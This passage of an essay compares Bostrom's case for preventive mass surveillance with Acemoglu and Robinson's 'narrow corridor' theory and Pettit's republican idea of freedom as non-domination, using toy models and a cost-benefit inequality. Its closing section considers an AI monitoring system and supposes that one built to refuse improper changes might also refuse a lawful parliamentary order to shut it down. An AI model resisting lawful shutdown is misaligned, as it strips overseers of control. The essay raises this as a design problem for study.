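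Suppose society starts at 0.4 and the state at 0.9. The gap is 0.5 and h is only 0.5, so both players lose about 0.023 per unit of time. After two units society drops below 0.35, where investment costs more, and its decline speeds up. Society reaches zero after about nine units, when the state has fallen to about 0.64. Without a rival, the state then drifts down to about 0.40. It started with 50% more capacity than the state in the other country and ended with less than half as much.

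Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that evenly matched players invest the most, so it is not surprising that it predicts the strongest states in balanced countries. Trust plays no part in the basic version. The model shows that the theory is coherent, but testing whether it is true requires historical evidence. The prediction also depends on the players being impatient. If they care enough about the future, Acemoglu and Robinson find that every country ends up with a strong state and a strong society. They think impatience is realistic, since ruling families die out and foreign enemies destroy states.

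### Are shackled states really stronger?

The historical test in the same article compares Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. The Swiss cantons had popular assemblies that fought their local lords for centuries. Prussia's rulers crushed its assemblies, and Montenegro's clans resisted any state. Prussia collected about 5 per cent of national income in taxes in 1860, while Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that Switzerland collected about 10 per cent.

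The Swiss figure is shaky. Central government revenue was only about 1.8 per cent of national income, and because there were no historical estimates of what the cantons collected, the rest is inferred from the large share of taxes that went to local governments a century later. Taxation is also only one kind of state capacity. Between 1860 and 1871, Prussia led the defeat of Austria and France, which Switzerland could hardly have done.

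The evidence from China is more relevant to surveillance. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that fighting corruption and measuring the economy both depend on people telling the state the truth, which they are reluctant to do under a despot. The Chinese government had to ban illegal school fees five times after 2005. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became premier, called the country's GDP figures "man-made and unreliable" and preferred data on electricity use, rail cargo and bank lending.

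The claim that shackled states have more capacity is most convincing for services and taxation, which depend on information that people have to volunteer. It is doubtful for policing and surveillance, where the state can take information, particularly if cameras and AI make people's cooperation unnecessary. China's camps show that a state with poor statistics can still be very good at coercion.

### What if a new threat requires a stronger state?

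Acemoglu and Robinson argue in their last chapter that the state has to take on new responsibilities as the world changes, and they include complex security threats among the reasons. But they say society must become more capable and vigilant at the same time, or the country may leave the corridor.

Acemoglu and Robinson recommend building new coalitions and take Sweden in the Great Depression as their model. In 1933 the Social Democrats, supported mainly by workers, made a deal with the farmers' party that combined spending on jobs with protection for farm prices. The state became far more active in the economy, and Sweden remained a democracy.

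The formal model shows why this condition matters. Suppose a foreign threat adds 0.3 to the state's capacity in two countries. In the first, society is at 0.6 and the state at 0.1. Without the threat, the state would wither away, but the increase takes it to 0.4, and the state and society then both grow to the maximum. In the second, society is at 0.5 and the state at 0.7, and both are already growing. The same increase takes the state to 1 and widens the gap between them to 0.5, so society collapses. To prevent this, society would have had to rise to about 0.6 at the same moment.

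Acemoglu and Robinson think that something like this happened in Europe. The threat from the Habsburgs pushed the Swiss cantons to unite, and their assemblies stayed in charge. In Brandenburg-Prussia, which the Thirty Years' War had devastated, the ruler Frederick William wanted a better army. In 1653 the assembly of Brandenburg granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and let his own officials collect the taxes. Giving up control over collection was a mistake, because he no longer needed the assembly and began to tax without its consent. By 1659 the assemblies dealt only with local matters.

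Three cases cannot prove the general rule, and historians could surely find other reasons why Prussia and Switzerland diverged. But Prussia is a useful warning, because a temporary grant for a real danger left the ruler with an organization he could use for other purposes.

### Who is "society"?

The theory treats society as one player that wants liberty. In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, his review of the book, the economist Avinash Dixit (2021) objected that both "state" and "society" should be broken down into their parts. He pointed out that divisions of race, class, income and religion run through almost every society. He also wanted Acemoglu and Robinson to address examples that count against their thesis.

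Acemoglu and Robinson partly anticipate this. They admit that ignoring conflicts within society is a "huge simplification", but reply that their measure of strength already accounts for them. For example, they argue that India's caste system has left people too fragmented to contest power or monitor the state, so they count Indian society as weak. This is a reasonable answer when division leaves people unable to act.

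Shackling the state does not work as well when a majority acts together effectively against a minority. *The Narrow Corridor* describes "sundown towns" in the United States, which did not allow black people to stay after dark. In 1930, 44 of the 89 counties along Route 66 had such towns. The United States was in the corridor by this account, and many white citizens used their power to organize, vote and control their governments to keep black Americans down. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that liberty develops gradually inside the corridor, and that the compromises a country makes on its way in, such as the American one over slavery, can do harm for a long time.

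The people who are supposed to restrain the state may instead demand more surveillance. After a terrorist attack, a frightened majority could support close monitoring of a minority it blames. Society would be mobilized and the state responsive, but the minority would not be free.

Acemoglu has warned that a tyranny of the majority would be disastrous for freedom, and he wants constitutions and a firm commitment to minority rights to limit what democratic institutions may do. But this relies on written guarantees, which fail when society will not defend them, so a minority's protection depends on whether enough of the majority cares about the rights of others.

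Pierre Lemieux, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute in 2021, was more worried about the state's growth. Voters keep asking for more services and protection, so a state in the corridor keeps getting bigger, and society has to become more powerful to restrain it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that the state will grow and insist that society must keep up. But they offer no way to measure whether it has, so a country that gave its government new powers on this condition might learn that society had fallen behind only when it tried to take those powers back.

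## Where do the two arguments conflict?

Bostrom agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson that life without an effective state is bad. One of the cases in *The Narrow Corridor* is Cheyenne, Wyoming, which the railway reached in 1867. By December the local newspaper was advising readers to carry guns at night, and vigilantes were soon hanging suspected criminals. In 1892 a trainload of Texan gunmen and their local allies left Cheyenne with a list of seventy men to kill. Lawmen surrounded them, and the cavalry took them prisoner. Wyoming now has one of the lowest homicide rates in the United States.

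The two sides disagree about how much protection is enough. Acemoglu and Robinson think the state does too little in Lebanon and the Congo, but by Bostrom's standard every country does too little. His semi-anarchic default condition, a world with limited policing and limited global governance, includes the United States and Britain, which Acemoglu and Robinson treat as Shackled Leviathans. If civilization can survive only by leaving that condition, and liberty can last only in the narrow corridor, today's democracies may have to choose between survival and liberty.

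Bostrom worries about the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too, while Acemoglu and Robinson worry about rulers and officials, most of whom have an interest in expanding the state's power. These worries are compatible, and Bostrom's own account of human motives supports the second. He says that many people pursue money, power and status, and this would presumably be true of the people who ran a monitoring system.

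### Must a stronger state leave the corridor?

Bostrom's remedy, a state that could stop nearly every attempt at mass murder, would not necessarily be despotic. A state can be very powerful and stay in Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor as long as society controls it. Their leading example of a Shackled Leviathan is the United States, which has the world's strongest military and "a huge amount of information" about its citizens. In 1789 the American state had a tiny bureaucracy and provided few public services. It has grown for 230 years without leaving the corridor because, in their account, society let it gain power only as society's own control increased. Bostrom's state might therefore still be a Shackled Leviathan, and the two arguments conflict only if society's control cannot keep up with the state's power.

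This could happen in the formal model, which gives state and society the same maximum capacity, 1. Suppose AI monitoring lifted the state to 1.5 while society, even when fully organized, stayed at 1. The gap would be 0.5. In the earlier worked example, both sides grow only if the gap is below about 0.4, so society would decline even from full strength. Nobody knows whether monitoring would have this effect, since AI could also help citizens organize and watch officials.

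Very effective policing might also remove some of the ways society gains power. Acemoglu and Robinson stress that British women won the vote through their own efforts. Members of the Women's Social and Political Union, founded in 1903, refused to pay taxes, chained themselves to railings outside Parliament and bombed the summer house of David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer. Women could vote in parliamentary elections by 1918. Bostrom wants to suppress only acts that almost everyone strongly condemns, which probably include the bombing but not the protest at the railings. But a state able to stop the bombing could probably stop the other protests too, if it chose. If it did, society would have to rely on elections and courts alone, and Acemoglu and Robinson think these work better when people can also resist in other ways.

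A weak state can also endanger the corridor. Research by Acemoglu and four colleagues found that experience of democracy makes people support it only if it delivers what they want, including peace and stability. A democracy that lost several cities to terrorists would probably not keep its citizens' support for long. Acemoglu also notes that many governments used the COVID-19 pandemic as an excuse to tighten their control, and that some of the new controls outlasted it. A black ball could therefore push a country out of the corridor even if the country had refused to prepare for one.

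### Hours against generations

Bostrom thinks the authorities might have only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery. In Acemoglu and Robinson's history, society takes much longer to gain control over the state. Solon's reforms in Athens came 86 years before those of Cleisthenes, and several tyrants ruled in between. Acemoglu says trust between state and society develops gradually, often painfully, and is easier to destroy than to build.

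Bostrom suggests building the monitoring system in advance and keeping it on standby, which would give society years to prepare. But to "trust and verify", citizens need to see how an institution behaves, as they can when a tax office spends or collects their money. While the monitoring system was dormant, they could judge only its plans and its operators' promises. Once an emergency put it into use, they might be too frightened to judge it well.

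Secrecy would make this worse. If the danger were a recipe anyone could follow, the government could not explain the danger without spreading the recipe. Bostrom mentions Howard Morland, who published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in the American magazine *The Progressive* in 1979. Morland objected that letting a few experts declare subjects off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. He was right that secrecy weakens accountability, though publishing a bomb's design is a questionable way to restore it. In Bostrom's emergency, people might have to accept the most intrusive powers in their history on evidence they could not see.

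It could be just as hard to tell when the emergency was over. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes once there is an affordable defence against the technology, but some might never close. The officials who ran the system would know the most about the remaining danger and would have an interest in exaggerating it.

### Can anyone design the shackles?

Bostrom hopes that structured transparency, in which several independent parties must consent before the system can operate, could make monitoring both effective and hard to abuse. He sees no fundamental technical barrier, though he leaves open how likely this is in practice. By contrast, Acemoglu and Robinson write of liberty that "You can't engineer any of this", and Acemoglu told MIT News that it does not come from "clever institutional design".

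Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that people in power can be relied on to restrain one another, partly because they may join forces instead, as Gilgamesh and Enkidu did. Bostrom gives an example in a note. The Soviet Union had three briefcases that could authorize a nuclear launch, and at one point during the coup of August 1991 the plotters held all three. A surveillance system that needed three separate permissions could fail in the same way.

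Acemoglu and Robinson's own history includes many successfully designed institutions. Under the Athenian law of ostracism, the assembly could decide each year whether to banish someone. If at least 6,000 people voted and half of them agreed, each citizen wrote a name on a piece of broken pottery, and the man with the most votes had to leave. Around 476 BCE the Athenians banished Themistocles, who had led them to victory over the Persians at Salamis, partly because they thought he was becoming too powerful. The rule was clever, and it worked because thousands of citizens were prepared to use it. By contrast, the rulers of the United Arab Emirates set up a Gender Balance Council without society's participation, and in 2018 all of its awards went to men.

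Bostrom's idea of showing suspicious clips to a hundred random citizens is a little like Athens choosing its council by lot, but his citizens would judge suspects, while the Athenians could judge the powerful. A more Athenian system would let citizens inspect the officers and shut the system down. Cryptography could require three keys to open a file, but it cannot ensure that any keyholder would ever refuse. The two sides are closer on design than their language suggests.

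### Who may impose the system, and who may refuse it?

The two arguments conflict more sharply over legitimacy. Bostrom notes that, under his hypothesis, one superpower could become dominant and impose a solution on everyone else. He isn't recommending this, but Acemoglu and Robinson would call that way of escaping vulnerability despotic. Even if its own citizens controlled the superpower, it would be a despot to foreigners, who would have no say in it.

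Britain's rule over Nigeria shows how this can happen. In the decade when British women won the vote, Frederick Lugard, who governed Nigeria, began imposing chiefs on the Tiv to keep order, collect taxes and organize labour. The Tiv had never had rulers of this sort. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, they turned to a religious cult that accused the chiefs of witchcraft and stripped them of their authority. By the summer of 1939 most social and economic activity in Tivland had stopped. An authority that people never accepted may therefore also be ineffective, although cameras and AI might make it less dependent on their cooperation than Lugard was.

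The same disagreement arises when a country refuses to take part. Bostrom calls a state "delinquent" if it rejects the necessary safeguards because it values privacy. In *The Narrow Corridor*, people win their rights through refusals like this, as when American states held out for a Bill of Rights. If other countries could override such a refusal, a society would lose one of its best ways of bargaining for control.

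But the refusing state would also endanger everyone else. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, foreigners would be at the mercy of that state's laboratories and have no say in how it ran them. Acemoglu and Robinson also do not treat every refusal as wise, since fear of a strong state is why Lebanon has such a weak one.

Bostrom leaves some room for compromise, because he would accept any alternative to ubiquitous monitoring that prevented misuse with almost perfect reliability. Strict laboratory controls in a country that kept its privacy laws might qualify. The two arguments still conflict over dangers that only ubiquitous monitoring could stop. *The Narrow Corridor* gives little guidance on those dangers, because it is mostly about the balance of power within one country at a time.

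### Who could shackle a global authority?

Bostrom suggests that people who value national sovereignty could reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible as nuclear war. They would still need a way to control that government. Within a country, people restrain the state through elections, associations, strikes and protests, which all depend on their ability to act together. The world's 8.2 billion people have much weaker ties to one another than people within a country do. Bostrom concedes that a global institution would be further from the people it governed, so it might seem less legitimate and be more likely to drift from the public interest.

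National governments might restrain a global authority by sharing power within it, as Lebanon's religious communities do in their state. The Lebanese president has to be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim, and each community can block the others. This makes the state hard for one group to capture, but also slow to act. When the prime minister resigned in 2013, politicians took a year to agree on a new government. A global authority with so many vetoes could not respond to a black ball within hours, but its members would find it much harder to restrain an authority that could act without their consent.

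If a world government became despotic, the change might be irreversible. West Germany returned to the corridor only after foreign armies had defeated the Nazis, and a world government would face no foreign armies. Some dictatorships have collapsed without an invasion, including those in Southern Europe in the 1970s, but they had freer neighbours where exiles could live and organize, and a world government would have no neighbours.

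This is a strong reason to prefer national systems linked by a treaty wherever these would be enough. Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone depletion as a case in which countries solved a global problem together. The protocol is a weak precedent for weapons or advanced AI, because governments are much less willing to compromise when they think their security is at stake.

### The trade-off as an inequality

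A simple calculation helps to show how these disagreements affect the decision. A system of ubiquitous monitoring is worth building if

p × r × D > q × T

where:

- p is the chance that a black ball will appear and devastate civilization if nobody builds the system.
- r is the share of that risk that the system would remove.
- D is the loss from devastation.
- q is the chance of lasting despotism that the system adds.
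- T is the loss from that despotism.

The left side is the expected harm that the system prevents, and the right side is the expected harm that it causes. Suppose p is 5 per cent, r is 0.8, and T is half as large as D. The left side is then 0.05 × 0.8 × D, or 0.04D, and the right side is q × 0.5D. The system is therefore worth building only if q is below 0.08, meaning that it adds less than 8 percentage points to the chance of lasting despotism.

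These numbers are only illustrations, and the result changes a lot with them:

| Assumption | p | r | T | q must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 0.8 | 0.5D | 8% |
| Black ball less likely | 1% | 0.8 | 0.5D | 1.6% |
| Black ball more likely | 20% | 0.8 | 0.5D | 32% |
| Narrower measures already remove half the risk | 5% | 0.3 | 0.5D | 3% |
| Despotism twice as bad as devastation | 5% | 0.8 | 2D | 2% |

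The value of p depends on what is in the urn, which Bostrom treats as an open question. When a government considers monitoring, p should count only the dangers that monitoring could stop. Monitoring does little about arms races between states, so a government that mainly feared a race between AI developers in rival countries should use a smaller p for monitoring than for a treaty.

The value of r depends on how many plotters the system would miss, and on what governments could do without it. If checks on laboratories and their suppliers removed half the risk with little danger to liberty, watching everyone would remove only another 0.3, and the limit on q would fall to 3 per cent. This comparison is probably the most useful for policy, because few governments would have to choose between watching everyone and doing nothing. Bostrom also points out that the power leaders gain by watching everyone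 might make them more prone to foolish decisions that cause a disaster by accident.

Acemoglu and Robinson's argument is mainly about q. Haste in an emergency, secret evidence, unused safeguards and imposition by outsiders would all increase it. Bostrom's best reply is that q includes only the *added* risk. He thinks society might drift into something close to total surveillance anyway, through convenient apps, targeted advertising and public demands to stop crimes such as child abuse. If he is right, a careful system might add little risk, or even reduce it by replacing a worse one.

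However, the added risk accumulates for as long as the system exists. If the 5 per cent chance of a black ball covers a century, the 8 per cent limit on despotism must cover the same century. This is a demanding standard, equal to about 1 chance in 1,200 each year. Acemoglu, citing Freedom House, notes that democracy scores fell in sixty countries in 2021 and rose in only twenty-five. A lower score is far from lasting despotism, but it suggests that democratic control often weakens.

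How T compares with D depends mostly on whether the despotism is global and whether it can end. A dictatorship that ruled one country for a generation would probably be much less bad than the death of 15 per cent of humanity, but a permanent global one might be worse.

A defender of non-domination, or freedom from anyone's power to interfere at will, would say that the calculation leaves out a cost. It counts the harm of monitoring only if despotism follows. If the system gave officials the power to interfere with people at will, they would lose some freedom on the first day, even if nobody ever abused it. That loss would be certain, so it needs its own term, C, and the condition becomes

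p × r × D > q × T + C

If C were only 1 per cent of D, the limit on q in the original example would fall from 8 to 6 per cent. If C were 4 per cent of D, the system would not be worth building even if it could never lead to despotism.

The same critic might object to who does the calculation. An official who estimates p from secret evidence, and q for a system the official's own agency would run, is deciding how free everyone else will be. Even if the estimates were accurate, the public would not control that decision. Some would also reject the whole method, because a large enough D could justify almost any loss of liberty.

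Bostrom could reply that people aren't free if they live at the mercy of anyone who can destroy a city. Acemoglu and Robinson would have to agree, since they say liberty requires an end to dominance "whatever its source". This is a good reply to anyone who ignores the danger, but it does not eliminate C. C would be smaller if citizens could inspect the system, challenge its decisions and shut it down, because officials would then have less power to interfere at will.

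## Does surveillance by a well-meaning state still take away freedom?

C in the last calculation was the freedom that people would lose on the first day of monitoring, before anyone abused it. Some philosophers would say that C is zero. On the view Isaiah Berlin defended, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices, so an honest watcher who leaves them alone takes no freedom from them. Acemoglu and Robinson instead follow Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which equates freedom with non-domination, and by that definition even a good watcher can make people unfree.

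### The kindly master

Pettit calls his theory republican because it goes back to the Roman republic. Roman writers contrasted the free person with the slave, and they counted even a kind master's slave as unfree. The slave might visit the market and spend hours with friends, but only while the master was in a good mood. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares this slave to a wife whose husband has legal powers over her that he never uses, and to a worker whose employer could fire anyone at any time. All three can do as they like, but only with someone else's permission.

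Pettit counts three things as interference: removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and deceiving or manipulating someone about it. One person dominates another by having the power to do these things more or less at will, with little difficulty or danger.

Pettit's argument for this definition extends one of Berlin's. Hobbes thought that people lose freedom only when something stops them from doing what they want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. He concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including those nobody wants to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them. A prisoner who charms a guard into allowing a walk in the park is still a prisoner, for much the same reason as one who no longer wants to go out.

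This is convincing about slaves and prisoners, since others control almost everything they do. But nearly everyone could interfere with someone else in some small way, so Pettit limits the theory. He counts people as unfree only if others have power over their "basic liberties", such as speech, religion, association, movement and the choice of a job, and they lack adequate protection against it. By his "eyeball test", people have adequate protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the others' power to interfere. Because the test depends on whether people have good reason for fear, a timid person can pass it and a brave person who defies a tyrant fails it.

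Acemoglu and Robinson also draw on economics to point out that if a threat is frightening enough, everyone obeys and nobody has to carry it out. A secret police force that everyone feared might arrest hardly anyone, so the number of arrests would be a poor measure of how free people were.

### How a state can interfere without dominating

For Berlin, every law takes away some freedom, though the loss may be worth it. Pettit thinks interference does not dominate people who control it. For example, Ulysses' sailors were following his own orders when they refused to untie him from the mast.

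A state is a harder case, because no citizen can give it orders alone. Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that a state's coercion does not dominate citizens if they share equally in controlling those in power. In the chapter *Democratic control*, he says the people's influence must be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious. Roughly, everyone must have a share of it, it must not depend on the government's goodwill, and it must be strong enough to push the government in a direction that people find acceptable.

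Citizens will still sometimes lose, and Pettit's test is whether they can put an unwelcome decision down to tough luck. If the police install a camera on every street, a resident who dislikes the one outside the door can do so. If the police install cameras only in the districts of a minority that the majority distrusts, residents there can reasonably see a hostile will behind the decision.

These conditions require much more than elections. A voter who opposes one surveillance programme gets a vote every few years, on hundreds of issues at once, and may not know the programme exists. So the people watched by a democracy's monitoring system do not necessarily control it.

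### A system run by good people

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, AI interprets video and audio from a device that everyone wears. If all its officers were honest and kind, innocent people would suffer no interference apart from having to wear the device. Pettit would still call them unfree if the officers could interfere with them at will.

This argument has a gap, because watching someone is not interference by Pettit's own definition. A secret observer removes no options, adds no penalties and tells no lies. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher suggests that there would be almost nothing to debate if all the data went to a distant galaxy and could never affect how anyone was governed.

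Surveillance can increase domination because the watcher is usually a state, which already has police and prisons. A government that wants to punish people for attending a meeting first has to find out who was there. Surveillance removes that difficulty, and in Pettit's theory the degree of domination depends partly on how difficult it is for the powerful to interfere.

The historian Quentin Skinner, who revived this idea of freedom alongside Pettit, applied it to surveillance in an interview with Richard Marshall. The interview was extended after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data American and British intelligence agencies were collecting. William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, had told the House of Commons that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. Skinner replied that people lose liberty because someone has the power to read their emails, even if no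 one reads them. He thought officials' promises to use the power only for the common good did not solve the problem, because "What is offensive to liberty is the very existence of such arbitrary power." He made the same objection to social media companies' promises in Biały's *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*.

Surveillance can take away people's freedom even if they don't know about it. Pettit holds that someone who learns only afterwards that another person had power over them was unfree at the time. Andrew Roberts (2015) uses this to explain why privacy matters even when its loss has no visible effect. He argues that people can be dominated through a loss of privacy that they never discover and that never leads to interference.

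Skinner also said that freedom is guaranteed only where there is no surveillance, but then accepted that security might require some. If it does, he said, people must know in advance which activities the state watches, why, and what penalties they could face, and the agencies must answer to Parliament as well as to ministers. These statements are consistent if surveillance always takes away some liberty and the safeguards only make the loss acceptable. C in the earlier inequality would then always be above zero, whereas on Pettit's theory it could fall to zero if the people controlled the system completely. Skinner's version is probably the better guide to real institutions, since no public has that much control over an intelligence agency.

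### A system that nobody has switched on

Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby. Pettit happens to use the same word for the control held by someone who could interfere but doesn't.

Philip Pettit objects to a government holding unchecked power over people, even if it uses that power kindly. An example from the 1760s shows why. After protests in the American colonies, the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed the colonists' printed paper, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit said the colonists' complaint was that Parliament had proved a kindly boss but was still the boss. A government that builds cameras into every home and promises to leave them off is in a similar position, because it could still turn them on.

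A sceptic might say that any government could build such a system someday, so by this reasoning all governments already dominate their citizens. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) answers this kind of objection by distinguishing what is possible *for* an agent from the mere possibility *that* something will happen. It is possible for an employer to fire a worker today, so the employer dominates the worker now. It is only possible that a stranger will someday buy the company and gain the same power, so the stranger is a risk but does not yet dominate the worker.

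A government that has already installed its surveillance cameras is like the employer. One that would first have to pass a law, find the money and spend ten years on construction is more like the stranger. Both might end up watching everyone, but only the first already has the power to do so. The years of work needed are therefore a protection. Doing that work in advance, as Bostrom wants, would remove it. *How to be free when the state is watching* (Horňanová, 2024) compares liberal and republican views of mass surveillance and also concludes that the republican view better explains how the capacity for surveillance limits freedom.

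Most designs would fall between these cases. If several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could switch the system on, no single official could do so at will. But Pettit thinks that a group can dominate someone if its members know that the others will back them. He imagines a person entering a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the rest would join in the abuse. Similarly, if three bodies know that none of them will ever refuse, requiring all three to agree protects people no better than requiring one to.

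### Where republicans disagree about surveillance

Republican theorists disagree about whether clear rules are enough to prevent domination. Frank Lovett, who has often written with Pettit, argues that power does not dominate people if effective rules limit it and everyone knows the rules, because people can then plan around them. The usual counterexample is the pass laws of apartheid South Africa, which stated precisely where black people could be and when. Lovett accepts that on his definition these laws could be unjust and oppressive without dominating people.

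By the same reasoning, a Panopticon with complete and public rules would not dominate anyone. This seems too lenient, since publishing the rules would satisfy few people who objected to it. Pettit requires power to follow the interests of the people under it, whether or not the powerful want it to. That is a better test for monitoring, though harder to apply.

Matthew Hall argues in a chapter of Viola and Laidler's *Trust and Transparency in an Age of Surveillance* (2022) that publishing the rules of surveillance can leave people less free. After Snowden's revelations, Britain passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which made the scope of its surveillance more public. Hall thinks such laws tell people that someone may be watching but leave it unclear what counts as "extremism" or a "threat", so people censor themselves more. He calls this "hierarchical transparency" because the watchers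 still decide what to reveal and whom to watch.

Hall concludes that Snowden's disclosures reduced people's liberty in one important way. But by his own account, people were already unfree before the disclosures and didn't know it. The caution they have shown since is a real harm, but they could hardly have challenged a system they had never heard of.

Hall's remedy is "horizontal transparency", which would let people see and contest the purposes and effects of surveillance as well as its legal basis. Tribunals, community panels and independent task forces could block a programme even after a legislature had approved it. He wants these because the surveillance that a majority approves often falls mostly on other people. He admits that the most heavily watched groups usually have the least power to use such bodies, and thinks society would have to become more equal for them to work well.

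J. Matthew Hoye and Jeffrey Monaghan (2018), in *Surveillance, Freedom and the Republic*, argue that surveillance has outgrown the usual republican institutions. Danaher explains two of their reasons. First, Pettit traces domination to an agent, either a person or an organized body, but Hoye and Monaghan describe surveillance as "functionally agentless". So many secretive and overlapping organizations take part that no single one matters much, and people adjust their behaviour to the whole network. Second, republicans favour setting institutions against one another, which Hoye and Monaghan think backfires when surveillance is cheap, because each rival institution becomes another watcher.

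Danaher doubts the first reason, since Pettit already allows that organizations can be agents. The second matters for designing a monitoring system, because giving three agencies a veto over one system reduces the power of each, while giving each agency its own system triples the surveillance. Bostrom's structured transparency is closer to the veto arrangement. Hoye and Monaghan themselves propose stronger privacy and a dedicated "antipower", a means for citizens to resist surveillance.

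Republican arguments can also support state surveillance, since the police may need it to protect people from private domination, for instance by a trafficking gang. If so, a technology company that blocks it on its own initiative may be doing wrong. The state would still need restraint, and legal liability could give technology companies a reason to join civil society groups in defending users' privacy. But companies that depend on government contracts might prefer to side with the government.

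### Does an unused power matter?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that people lose freedom only when they are prevented from doing something, so possible abuse should count only in proportion to its probability. If a critic had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly jailed this year by a kindly dictator, and a 1 in 500 chance with an elected government under firm popular control, they would say that the critic was freer under the dictator, other things being equal.

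Pettit agrees that people should worry more as the probability rises, but he thinks they can also complain that someone has this power over them at all. He could add that the critic might reduce the risk further by flattering the dictator, and that it would be odd if flattery made people free. Carter and Kramer have a good answer. The flatterer can no longer both speak bluntly and stay out of jail, and they count losing that combination as a loss of freedom.

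The two sides therefore differ most over a ruler who would never punish anyone for what they said. This case is rare in politics, because nobody can vouch for a ruler's successors. Carter and Kramer would also have little reason to rely on the goodwill of a monitoring system's first operators, since even a small annual risk of abuse becomes large over a century. But if Carter and Kramer are right, C is the same thing as the risk of abuse and should not be a separate term in the inequality.

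Thomas Simpson objects that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense, because any group strong enough to protect someone is also strong enough to harm them. Laws may protect a citizen from the police, but the police and the courts could together ignore the laws. The public might be expected to stop them, but it could also turn on the citizen.

Lovett and Pettit replied in 2019 that a crowd of people who might someday combine is not yet an agent with power over anyone. They would first have to know that they could act together. This is a fair reply about scattered citizens, but it doesn't apply to a monitoring agency, which is already organized. Pettit gives the example of a team of lifeguards with plans for a few kinds of emergency. If they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, he says, they would dominate everyone on the beach. An agency that could decide who was safe enough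 to walk the streets would dominate the public in the same way.

Niko Kolodny, who developed Simpson's objection in 2023, thinks republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery and caste. He thinks people mainly object to being inferior to someone else. According to Pettit's summary, Kolodny holds that inferiority arises only between individuals who are aware of it, and that limits on it, fair rules or an easy way out can make it less objectionable. This explains why monitoring everyone, including ministers, would be less insulting than Bostrom's milder variant, in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the device.

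But Kolodny's view gives little reason to object to a secret system or one that nobody has switched on. He also thinks that a state cannot be a person's superior, because it makes no sense to compare the rank of an individual with that of an organization. The officials who run the state can be superiors, though, and he accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable. His account therefore works better as a supplement to Pettit's than as a replacement.

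### What if the neighbours are the danger?

Pettit's theory also offers an argument for monitoring, because private individuals and gangs can dominate people too. Pettit thinks a mugger can dominate someone for a few minutes just by having the opportunity to interfere with them. Acemoglu and Robinson describe Lagos in the 1990s, where gangs known as "area boys" extorted money from businessmen and sometimes murdered them. Someone they spared one day still had to be careful the next. The writer Wole Soyinka never went anywhere in the city without a pistol.

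If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, as in Bostrom's story, any neighbour could destroy the city. People might hesitate to complain about the noise next door, and nobody could be confident of passing the eyeball test. If living under a neighbour's power is itself a loss of freedom, people would be less free even in years when no bomb went off. A believer in non-domination therefore has reason to want protection for the sake of freedom as well as survival.

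The strength of this reason depends on how many people have the power. If only fifty laboratories could make a deadly pathogen, the public would be at the mercy of those laboratories, and controlling them would be enough. The strength of the reason also depends on what people know, because Pettit thinks that agents must be aware of a power to have it. The neighbours would therefore dominate no one before anyone discovered the bomb recipe. People would begin to lose freedom as the recipe spread, which is a reason to treat publishing it as a harm in itself.

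A neighbour can already kill with a kitchen knife or a car, yet most people in safe countries look their neighbours in the eye without fear. Pettit can say that law and custom protect them adequately. But that protection is adequate partly because such attacks are rare, so Carter and Kramer are at least partly right. Whether people have good reason to fear their neighbours depends on how likely an attack is and how many it would kill, as well as on who has the power.

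Pettit recognizes that a state that can protect people from one another can probably dominate them too. Hobbes thought people should accept this. In the interview with Marshall, Skinner says that Hobbes admitted in 1640 that people who submit to a ruler for the sake of peace give up their liberty. Two years later, Hobbes redefined liberty as the absence of external obstacles, so that submitting no longer meant giving it up.

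A republican cannot escape the problem that way, and has to demand both protection and control over the state that provides it. Narrower measures, such as watching the fifty laboratories, are better where they would stop the danger, because they give officials power over fewer people. If only uncontrolled monitoring of everyone could stop it, people would be unfree whether or not they accepted the monitoring. Survival would then be a strong reason to accept it, but they should not call the result freedom.

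### Would an incorruptible AI be different?

Most of these worries are about people, who may be greedy, vindictive or afraid of their superiors. An AI that nobody could bribe or frighten might seem to avoid these problems. A defender might add that the AI would only perform a task, like a smoke alarm, while people still governed.

When an AI does the monitoring, performing a task is hard to separate from governing. Judging whether someone is assembling a bomb is a task. But if the police stop everyone the AI flags, and no one has the time or authority to overrule it, the AI is effectively deciding who may move about freely, which is part of governing.

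Pettit's theory applies to AIs as well as people, because he counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues a goal as circumstances change, guided by its picture of its surroundings. A capable monitoring AI would fit this description. If it could interfere with people at will and they had no control over it, it would be like a kindly master who stayed kind. Carter and Kramer would consider that a great improvement, because abuse would be less likely. Lovett might approve too, if the AI followed published rules exactly. Pettit would say that people still depended on the AI's permission.

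A vote to accept the AI would not guarantee freedom from domination either. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares three ways of basing a state's legitimacy on the will of its people and finds that only control ensures that the state doesn't dominate them. If people voted to give an AI power permanently, they would have no control over that power afterward.

The people who train and update the AI would also have power over everyone it watches, and they could be bribed. Engineers could try to make the AI refuse improper changes. But the better it was at refusing a corrupt minister, the more likely it would be to refuse a parliament that had lawfully decided to shut it down. It would need a reliable way to tell lawful orders from improper ones, and someone would have to decide in advance whose orders counted as lawful.

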